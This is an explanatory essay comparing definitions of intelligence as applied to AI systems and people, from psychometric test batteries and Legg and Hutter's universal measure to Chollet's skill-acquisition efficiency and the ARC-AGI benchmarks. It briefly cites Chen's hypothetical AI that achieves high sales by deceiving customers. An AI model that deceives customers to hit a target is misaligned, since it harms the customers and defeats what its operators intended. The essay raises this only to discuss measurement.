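The scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published AGI Score for a 2026 model. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added that newer models had made him more confident.

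Newer models have almost certainly gained some points. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to notice that an unstated rule has changed and to find the new one. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But adaptation is worth only 1 point, and a good result on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a model would earn any of the 10 points for memory storage.

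According to the same report, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, without specifying a definition or a test. People could at least check such a claim domain by domain with the CHC-based definition.

### A rank among people

The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, objected that an intelligence test is not a measure like a ruler. People have learned to isolate length, so they can measure a soldier and a brick in the same way. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people, and no machine belongs to that population. A psychologist can still calculate where a machine's result would fall, but that does not establish whether the result measures intelligence.

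Boring's rule for animals suggests how to answer it. He thought an animal used some special ability to get through a maze, but he would not count the maze as an intelligence test until researchers had shown a correlation with intelligence. By the same rule, a pattern puzzle that tests intelligence in people might test something else in an LLM. Researchers would have to establish measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups.

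Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem because most of their pass marks are fixed rather than based on a ranking. For example, an AI system passes one test if it remembers the phone number. They still have to assume that the ten domains are the right ones for a machine.

### Abilities that humans lack

Psychologists found the CHC abilities by analysing how people's test results differ. If no human has an ability, it produces no differences in the results and can't appear on the list. The list therefore leaves out a bat's skill at finding insects by echo and anything that only a machine could do, such as reading a thousand contracts at the same time.

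The choice of tests matters little for people, because those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. It matters a lot for GPT-5, which has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. If the framework had kept all 16 of McGrew's abilities with equal weights, and GPT-5 had got zero on the extra six, GPT-5's score would have been about 36% instead of 57%. If the framework had instead added three abilities at which GPT-5 outperforms everyone, the score would have been about 67%.

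The scale also stops at the human standard, so an AGI Score can show where a machine falls short of people but not how far it is ahead of them. A system with expert knowledge of every science gets the same 2 points as one that passes two school subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they want to know whether a system matches one educated person, not all educated people combined.

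### People who cannot take the tests

Under a strict test-based definition, some people would also count as less intelligent even though nobody would consider them so. A deaf adult would lose at least 8 points on the AGI framework because it tests recognising speech, distinguishing speech sounds, judging music and remembering sounds. The example questions are in English, and those on popular culture focus on the United States, so a well-educated adult from rural China might do much worse than GPT-5.

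Psychologists deal with this by changing the test. Gottfredson's statement recommends a nonverbal test, or one in the person's own language, for people who do not understand English well. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with Boring's wording, because someone who changes a test that would underestimate a person must already think of intelligence as something other than the score. Changing the test also raises the question of which changes to allow for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give the Raven's puzzles in words as well as pictures.

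Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average, yet he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that a zero for memory storage is a serious defect, even though an ordinary IQ test can miss it. But few people would say that Molaison had no general intelligence, so it is doubtful that a machine must pass the memory storage part to have any.

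### Rising scores

The Flynn effect is a problem for anyone who takes Boring's definition literally. In 1987, James Flynn compared test results from 14 countries. Young Dutch men who took a test of abstract patterns for military service in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those who took it in 1952. That is 1.33 standard deviations, so the average man tested in 1982 would have outscored about 91% of the men tested in 1952.

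Dutch IQ scores rose so much within 30 years that, if intelligence is what the tests measure, the Dutch became far more intelligent. Flynn rejected this because such a change should have brought an obvious surge of discoveries and inventions, and he concluded that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. American children's gains were also uneven. They improved greatly at saying what two things have in common but hardly at all in vocabulary and arithmetic. In Norway, scores rose at first but then fell among men born after about 1975.

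Defenders can reply that a test may rank people correctly within a generation even if the average score changes, just as measuring height still identifies tall people after everyone has grown taller. This works for people because psychologists normally compare them with others of their own age and time, but a machine belongs to no generation. A machine that only matched the average Dutch recruit of 1982 would have scored clearly above the average recruit of 1952, so anyone who claims that an LLM is "smarter than the average human" needs to specify the year of the human scores used for comparison.

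### Humans as the only example

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their use of human tests by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". Without that example, they would have had to choose a list of abilities in some other way, which might have been more arbitrary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a taxonomy of human cognition. Human performance matters in practice too, since an employer considering giving an accountant's work to an AI system wants to know what the accountant can do that the system can't.

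In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any general intelligence, "artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If she is right, an educated adult has one useful mixture of abilities among many possible ones.

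The defenders' reply does not depend on settling this. Whether an AI system can do what an educated adult can do is a clear question, and human tests are a reasonable way to approach it. They are less suitable for defining intelligence in general, because humans are a single example, and one example cannot show which of its features are essential. If pigeons were the only flying things anyone had seen, a list of their abilities might include flapping and landing on branches. That list would be a fair test of an artificial pigeon, but a jet aircraft would do badly on it despite flying faster and further than any bird. A definition that counted the jet as flying would have to describe what flying achieves, without referring to pigeons.

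## Intelligence as the ability to solve problems, whatever does the solving

Problem-solving definitions describe intelligence by what it achieves, so a person, a crow and a computer can all qualify. This approach became practical in the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs. They compared the programs' steps with those of people who thought aloud while solving the same puzzles, so they needed a description of problem solving that fitted both.

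They described it as a search through a space of possible states. On this view, we can define a problem by four things:

- a start, which is the state the solver begins in
- a goal, which is the state it has to reach
- the permitted moves from one state to another
- limits on resources such as time, memory or the number of moves.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move three discs of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. There are 27 permitted arrangements of the discs, and the shortest solution takes 7 moves. With ten discs, there are 59,049 arrangements and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. A player who moved at random would probably run out of time, but one who realised that the largest disc can move only once all the others are out of the way could work out the whole solution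 without a wrong move. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence consisted largely in being able to solve a problem by searching so few of the possibilities.

The limits are essential to the problem, because a system that tries every sequence of moves will eventually solve the puzzle. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes Newell and Simon's 1976 description, which requires behaviour that suits the system's ends and the demands of its environment "within some limits of speed and complexity".

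Newell and Simon thought that general intelligence requires a system that stores and manipulates symbols, such as words or digits, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. A person and a conventional computer program meet this condition. It is debatable whether an LLM does, since it works by multiplying very large arrays of numbers. Later problem-solving definitions mostly dropped the condition.

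### Minsky's hard problems

In the section "Intelligence" of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote that people usually use the word to mean "the ability to solve hard problems". An imaginary critic objects that this covers too much, since people needed intelligence to build the pyramids, yet tiny coral animals build even larger structures. Minsky replies that the coral animals do not solve any problem. Like birds, which never work out how to fly, they use a solution that evolution found long before they were born. He does not call evolution intelligent either, because people also use the word to emphasise speed and efficiency, and evolution is extremely slow.

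Each reply adds a condition to the definition. The first is that the solver must find the solution itself. This is hard to apply to an LLM, because its training may have already supplied much of the solution. The second is that the solver must be fast enough, but Minsky does not say how fast. Engineers now run simulated evolution on computers and sometimes get a useful design within days. If evolution is excluded only because it is slow, it is unclear why the simulated version should not count.

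Minsky also suggested that "intelligence" is our name for whichever mental processes we do not yet understand, and he was happy for its meaning to keep changing. This may be a good description of how people use the word, but comparisons need a fixed definition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would not change in this way. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they looked for what psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, including Gottfredson's, had in common. All of them describe something that deals with an environment. They also refer to success, which requires a goal, and to learning or adapting, which implies that the environment may contain surprises. One of the psychologists, Walter Bingham, had defined intelligence as the ability "of an organism to solve new problems". Legg and Hutter replaced the organism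 with an "agent", which can be anything that acts, and defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

The agent, π, is whatever takes in the history so far and chooses the next action. Legg and Hutter mention that this could be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. The environment, μ, is everything the agent deals with, such as a game or a maze. It must be computable, meaning a computer could in principle simulate it.

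V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot explain a goal to a dog but can give it a treat when it does the right thing. They allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best guess is "one", which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" is right 64% of the time, and an intelligent player would notice and switch to it. A player who takes longer to notice wins less, so V partly measures how quickly an agent learns.

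V is the total reward over the whole interaction, so it also reflects planning ahead. Chen worries that defining intelligence by reward favours greedy agents, such as a child who takes one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. That would be a fault if the tester judged each action by its immediate reward. Legg and Hutter describe a playground where the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and earns 16 times what resting would have earned in that round. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, apart from any random moves, and gets a lower V.

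K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits have no pattern, so a program that prints them has to be about as long as the string.

The factor 2^(−K) is the environment's weight in the total, and each additional bit of description halves it. Some unequal weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to be 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Simple environments count for more in the sum, so agents that expect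 simple patterns tend to score better.

The formula does not refer to what the agent is made of or how it works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that even an impossibly large table of prepared answers would be highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

They also leave out limits on computing resources, unlike Newell and Simon. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. That is a good reason not to divide the score by brain size, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary. In their framework the agent and the environment take turns, so a chess player who needed a century for each move could score as well as one who needed a minute. Someone who compares a person with a machine has to decide how long each may take, and it is clearer to state the time limit as part of the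 problem.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and their shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, so its score is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. A generalist gets 0.6 in each environment, so its score is 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.525, which makes it slightly more intelligent by this measure.

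Now suppose someone describes the same environments in another programming language, in which B needs 3 bits instead of 2. The weight of B falls to 1/8. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist now scores 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 0.45.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score if K = 1, 2, 3 | Score if K = 1, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
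| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.45 |

The order has reversed even though neither agent does anything differently. Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can add a program that translates the old language into the new one. This limit is reassuring for some purposes, such as predicting a sequence of digits, where a program that uses the same weights makes at most a fixed number of extra errors after a switch.

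Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that intelligence scores can depend heavily on the language used to describe environments. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none at all. They then choose a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent now scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. The change of language can be fairly small. Making every other environment's description about ten bits longer is enough, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and ten halvings divide it by roughly a thousand.

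Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to show that any behaviour a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, scores close to the top of the scale in some language. AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score in a given language, can score almost zero in another. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

They also call these languages unnatural, and a defender could say that nobody would choose one. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference to the scores of highly capable agents. But no one has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller that failed for mathematical reasons. One could require that programs be easy to translate into some standard language, but one would still have to choose the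 standard.

I think the objection rules out treating the score as a single objective number, but some comparisons still hold. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment scores at least as high in every language. Neither the specialist nor the generalist does at least as well as the other in every environment, and one bit was enough to reverse their order. Most comparisons between a person and an AI system are probably closer to this case, since each is better at some things.

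### Which environments count

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the weights would fall very quickly as descriptions got longer. An extra 100 bits of description cuts an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter use this to explain why Deep Blue, which could only play chess, has a very low score. They rank it below a simple learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and follows it 90% of the time. This fits the intuition that a system that can do only one thing is not very intelligent.

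But accounting and medicine also take many bits to describe, so being good at them would hardly affect the total directly. Nearly all of the total would come from very simple environments that no one cares about. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. If a doctor could score lower than a small program, the measure does not match the ordinary use of "intelligence" very well, however exact it is.

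Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, lists other ways to combine results: the worst result, the best result and an average with chosen weights. The generalist in the example scores higher on worst result (0.6 against 0), and the specialist scores higher on best result (1 against 0.6).

Giving all problems equal weight makes comparison impossible, though it might seem neutral. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, any two methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is as likely as its opposite. A method that predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow has no advantage on average if worlds in which it doesn't rise count just as much. Bruce Edmonds argued on this basis that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not weight environments equally, and Hernández-Orallo adds that real-world problems are not a random selection from all possible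 ones. These replies are convincing, but they mean that anyone who gives a single score has to decide which problems matter more.

### Why nobody can calculate K

Another difficulty with the formula is that no computer program can calculate K in general. If one could, we could use it inside a second program that goes through all strings of digits, shortest first, and prints the first one whose K is above a billion bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of up to a billion bits and infinitely many strings. The second program might be only a million bits long, including the part that calculates K. But it would print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

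We can still find upper limits on K, because K is no greater than the length of any program that produces the string. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and for some of those we cannot tell whether they will ever stop running.

Legg and Hutter do not regard this as a flaw in the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no set of tests can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter want to keep the definition and look for better tests. This is reasonable, but it means that a test can only estimate the score, and the estimate depends on which environments the tester picks.

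José Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on a related idea in the late 1990s. In his C-test, the test-taker predicts the next letter in a sequence. The complexity of each sequence is measured with a substitute for K that can be calculated because it also counts a program's running time. For example, a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. The test gave sensible results when people took it. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only predicts and never acts.

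### One test for people and a program

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues later added action. The motive, as Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, was that most tests in use have no basis in the theory of computation and cannot be given to every kind of system, from animals to machines. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, had given a simplified version of their test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and updates that estimate after every move.

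The test was a game played on a board of three to nine cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around the board in repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see the whole board but had to work out which character was which and where each would go next. A player who moved at random would earn zero on average. The seven boards had 350 moves in total, from 20 on the smallest to 80 on the largest. At four seconds a move, a person would finish in about 23 minutes.

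Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried to make the game fair to both people and the program. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, without hints such as a skull for Evil, while the program received a description of what was in each cell. The people were PhD students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

The people earned an average reward of 0.237 per move, and the program earned 0.259. The standard deviations were 0.150 and 0.122, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both tended to earn less when the characters' patterns were more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for the program.

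Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent at all, let alone as intelligent as a university researcher, and that the test was probably not general enough. Several details favoured the program. The team had chosen its two settings by trying 400 combinations on random boards, and it started each board afresh, whereas people could not forget the previous one. Good and Evil also never reacted to anything the player did.

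These are good reasons to doubt the result. Seven small boards are very few of all possible environments, and people might have done better on a longer or more varied test. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also had a firm opinion about the answer before they began. If researchers reject a test whenever it contradicts their opinion, they cannot learn anything from it. To avoid this, they would need to say in advance which problems a general test must include.

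### Problem-solvers without brains

If it does not matter what does the solving, some very simple organisms should count as intelligent too. The best-known example is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that is a single large cell with no neurons. In 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it spread through a small maze and then put food at two points connected by four routes. Within hours, the slime mould had withdrawn from the dead ends and formed a thick tube along the shortest route, or one of the shortest when two were nearly equal.

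This fits the four-part description of a problem quite well, since the slime mould has a start, a goal, a set of possible changes of shape and a limited supply of energy. It probably does not plan anything. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the others shrink, which is enough to leave the shortest route.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), by the biologist Michael Levin, describes how flatworms called planaria solve a problem that evolution had presumably never prepared them for. When researchers put the worms in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels through which potassium enters and leaves their cells, their heads burst. The worms then grow new heads that can tolerate barium by changing the activity of a very small number of genes. Levin treats this as a search through possible patterns of gene activity, just as an animal searches through possible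 positions in a maze.

Someone might object that on this approach even a river solves the problem of reaching the sea. In 1890, the psychologist William James offered a way to distinguish such cases from intelligence. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card that is in the way, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for another way round. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) builds on James's view of intelligence as flexible problem solving and applies it to organisms and machines. Levin has a similar example of a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence. It has to move away from its goal at first to get around the fence, and a system that only ever moves closer would get stuck.

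By this test, a river has very little intelligence, because it stops in the first hollow until the water overflows. The slime mould does somewhat better, and the dog does better still. There is no sharp boundary, but a definition meant for comparisons does not need one.

In 2025, Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed a way to measure such differences in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*. They compare a solver with blind chance:

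search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of a random search ÷ cost of the solver's search)

If a random search through a maze takes 10,000 steps on average and a mouse takes 100, the mouse's search efficiency is log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2. A score of 0 means the search is no better than chance, and each additional point means it takes a tenth as many steps. Chis-Ciure and Levin applied the measure to amoebae that follow a chemical signal and to the flatworms in barium.

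The measure includes the limits that Legg and Hutter left out, and it does not require K. But the score for the same behavior depends heavily on how we define a random search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm has to change five particular genes and succeeds after trying 100 combinations. If a random search would choose among 20,000 genes, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations and the worm scores 17.4. If we count only 500 genes that might affect potassium, there are about 2.6 × 10¹¹ and it scores 9.4.

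This is similar to the problem with description languages, but here it has a partial solution. When two solvers face the same problem, the effort a random search would take is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. If a mouse needs 100 steps in a maze and a robot needs 1,000, the mouse scores one point higher, however many steps a random search would take. This doesn't work across different problems, so we can't infer that a flatworm that scores 17 on one problem is more intelligent than a person who scores 5 on another. Comparing solvers on the same problem is safer, provided we can measure their effort in the same unit. This is easy for steps in a maze but harder when we compare a person's effort with a computer's.

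### Chen's objection to "complex"

Chen accepts that mice and slime moulds can solve mazes, sometimes faster than people, but points out that nobody would call them more intelligent than people for that reason. He concludes that the definition has to be restricted to complex problems, as Minsky restricted it to hard ones. But "complex" has no exact meaning. Using scissors takes most people little thought but may be difficult for a robot. Some AI systems are better at problems that people find complex than at ones people find simple.

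Another way to account for the slime mould is to define intelligence over a wide range of problems, as Legg and Hutter propose. Solving a maze then adds only a little to a solver's intelligence, so the definition need not exclude simple problems. A person can solve the maze and also an enormous number of other problems, such as reading a map or repairing a bicycle.

Legg and Hutter also suggest a meaning for "difficult" that does not refer to people. A problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complicated. A problem can be easy even in an enormously complicated environment, if that environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Their suggestion applies equally to people and machines, but measuring the complexity of a solution again requires K, so Chen is right that "complex" can only be approximated in practice.

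One could instead list the problems and the limits. Psychologists do this when they test people in "microworlds", simulated settings where a test-taker might have to raise a shop's revenue to a set level. Chen cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.43 between tests of complex problem solving and intelligence tests. The two kinds of test therefore share about 18% of their variance, so even among people they measure partly different things.

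When a system is tested on a list of problems, its score depends on which problems are on the list. Chen imagines an AI system that decides whom a bank should lend to. It judges Japanese men aged 25 to 40 very well, because their records were in its training data, but does little better than chance on a 50-year-old American. Its score therefore depends on how many applicants of each kind the tester includes. The score can still be useful, but only to someone who knows what was on the list.

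Chen also objects that a person inside a strong, fast robot would solve more problems without being any cleverer, which raises the question of what counts as part of the solver.

### When examiners run out of problems

Chen's last main objection is about testing very capable systems. If two AI systems solve every problem examiners set, the examiners need harder problems to tell the systems apart. Eventually they may need problems whose answers they do not know, and then they cannot mark the results.

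Mathematics has come close to this. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians. In 2026 Tier 4 became saturated, meaning the best AI systems solved nearly all its problems and scores no longer distinguished one system from another.

The next step is to use problems that nobody has solved. Examiners have no answer key for these, but they can ask for a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

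Lean proofs are a partial answer to Chen, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Examiners therefore don't have to be able to solve a problem to mark it. They can also rank systems by having them compete. No human can reliably judge the moves of the best chess programs, but it is easy to rank the programs by having them play one another. Hernández-Orallo lists this as one of the standard ways to evaluate AI, although it only shows how good a system is relative to its opponents.

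Neither method helps much with a problem such as reforming a country's pensions, because the results may take decades to appear and people disagree about what a good result would be. Chen gives the example of an AI system that achieves high sales by deceiving customers, and he doubts that we should rate its intelligence highly. If the examiners had ruled out deception, the system did not solve the problem, but if they had forgotten to, it solved the problem they set rather than the one they had in mind. For problems like these, examiners have to agree on the goal and the permitted actions before they can mark a solution.

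## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

A system can solve a problem without being good at solving problems in general, because someone may have prepared it for that one. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that prints it, the engineer did the thinking, and the program is useless on the next question. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that many celebrated AI systems are more like this program than they seem. Developers can improve a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data, but neither necessarily helps the system with unfamiliar tasks.

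One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. Chollet points out that we can't infer the same about a program that plays well. On his account, people had good reason to stop being impressed by computer chess after Deep Blue.

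### Chollet's definition

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. For each task, his formula comes down to:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He averages the result over the tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. He also allows for luck in training, so a learner that reaches the required level only half the time gets about half the credit.

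- Skill is the level the system has to reach, such as beating a good club player.
- Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts. A book of chess openings counts if the task is chess, but a telephone directory stored in the same program hardly does.
- Experience is the relevant information the system receives during training, as long as it is new to the system. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from 10 lessons, the next 90 do not count against it. If a slow learner needs all 100, they all count.
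- Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is zero if the simplest program that copes perfectly with the practice also copes with the test.

Chollet illustrates the last term with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be a "yes", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. If −0.1 had been a "no", the short rule would have been right instead. The example shows only that the simplest explanation of past data can fail on new data, which is a useful corrective to Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor.

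Now suppose two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, A after ten games and B after ten million. Chollet measures priors and experience as shares of the information in the shortest good solution. Say both systems start with a tenth of it, so their priors are 0.1. A takes in the rest almost the first time it appears, and its experience is 0.9. B needs the same information again and again, and its experience adds up to 7.9. If the skill is 1 and the generalization difficulty is 0.8 for both, the scores are:

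A: 1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.8

B: 1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 7.9) = 0.1

In this invented example, A scores eight times higher than B, rather than a million times, because most of B's games gave it no new information and so did not count. In practice, the generalization difficulty would probably be lower for B, since little in the test would be new to it after ten million games, and that would widen the gap between their scores.

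The formula also gives a low score to a system whose designer built in most of the solution. Suppose A learned in ten games only because its designer had built in 90% of the solution. Its priors are now 0.9 and its experience 0.1, which still add up to 1. But Chollet measures generalization difficulty relative to what the system started with, so A's generalization difficulty can be at most 0.1, and its score falls to 0.1 or less.

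Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because the formula relies on K, as Legg and Hutter's does. Chollet offers the formula as a guide and draws a simpler rule from it. Under this rule, two systems can be compared fairly if they start with similar knowledge and are given tasks that both can learn to a fixed level of skill. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to reach that level.

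Someone still has to choose the tasks used to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not refer to people, but Chollet thinks that at present we can sensibly assess intelligence only on human tasks. He also thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow.

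### New goals, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai share this worry about practice, but they deal with it by requiring the goal to be new to the test-taker, who ideally should not even know what type of question to expect. A student who gets top marks after working through ten years of past papers has shown achievement, which is roughly what someone has learned through teaching or practice. If the student practises long enough to become exceptionally good, we call that skill expertise. To show intelligence in this sense, the student would have to solve a kind of problem they had never been taught.

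In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps some expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence. They prefer their requirement to Chollet's definition because learning is only one part of human intelligence, and because it can be hard to tell how much generalization a task requires.

Neither A nor B is new to the board game by the end of its training, so a strict examiner would have to look at how each played the first time, whereas Chollet is interested in how quickly they improved after that.

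The novelty requirement also excludes the vocabulary questions found in many IQ tests, because nobody can answer them without having met the word before. Gignac and Szodorai themselves use a question about the meaning of "ambiguous" to illustrate objective scoring. Chollet accepts this exclusion and wants tests for AI to leave out acquired knowledge altogether. Leaving it out makes the concept of intelligence more exact but moves it further from ordinary use, since most people think a wide vocabulary is at least a sign of intelligence.

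### Adaptation and prediction

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which also takes the system's limits into account. For example, a doctor in an emergency has to choose a treatment before the test results come back, without time to consider every possible disease. A system that has every answer stored in advance never has this problem, so Wang's definition would exclude the impossibly large table of answers that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent.

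"Resources" in Wang's definition covers time and computing power. Chollet's formula leaves these out, although he says one could add computation, time, energy or risk. Including time and computing power is an advantage for comparing people with machines. But Wang's definition does not include a measure, and every real system is short of some resource, so it is hard to tell from the definition alone which of two systems adapts better.

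Chen requires an intelligent system to make accurate predictions and benefit from them, because theories based on prediction alone do not explain how a prediction leads to useful behaviour. For example, someone who always knows when it will rain but never takes an umbrella does not benefit from that knowledge.

Chen's definition doesn't refer to how a system became good at predicting. After training, A and B predict their opponents' moves equally well and win equally often, so they would seem equally intelligent. Chen could reply that A predicted better during its first few games. Which answer we prefer probably depends on whether we want to know how well A and B will play this game or how well they would learn a different one.

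### What the ARC-AGI tests involve

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. In one task, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Chollet avoided words and cultural symbols, and tried to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which even infants seem to have: an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and some basic ideas about number and shape. He kept 200 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

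He acknowledged weaknesses in the test. He had not shown that its scores predicted anything outside the test, and answers were graded only as right or wrong. He thought a better test would let test-takers try things out and would count how much feedback they needed.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, has since produced two successors. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, compared to 30 on the first version. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and is much closer to the test Chollet wanted. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, called environments, on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In an environment called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player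 has to work out that the goal is to copy a target picture.

The score depends on how many moves a player makes compared with a human baseline:

score for a level = (human moves ÷ player's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 moves scores 25%, and one that needs 100 moves scores 1%. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level by using fewer moves than the baseline, but its score for a whole environment can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

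Counting moves prevents a model from scoring well by trying everything. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report written before the launch, expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

### How people did

In 2019, Chollet relied on three people with high IQs, at least one of whom solved each task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a later study of the first version with 316 participants. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, usually with about ten people per environment. It gave them 90 minutes, allowed a single attempt at each environment and did not mention AI. It paid them a fixed fee and an extra $5 for each environment they solved.

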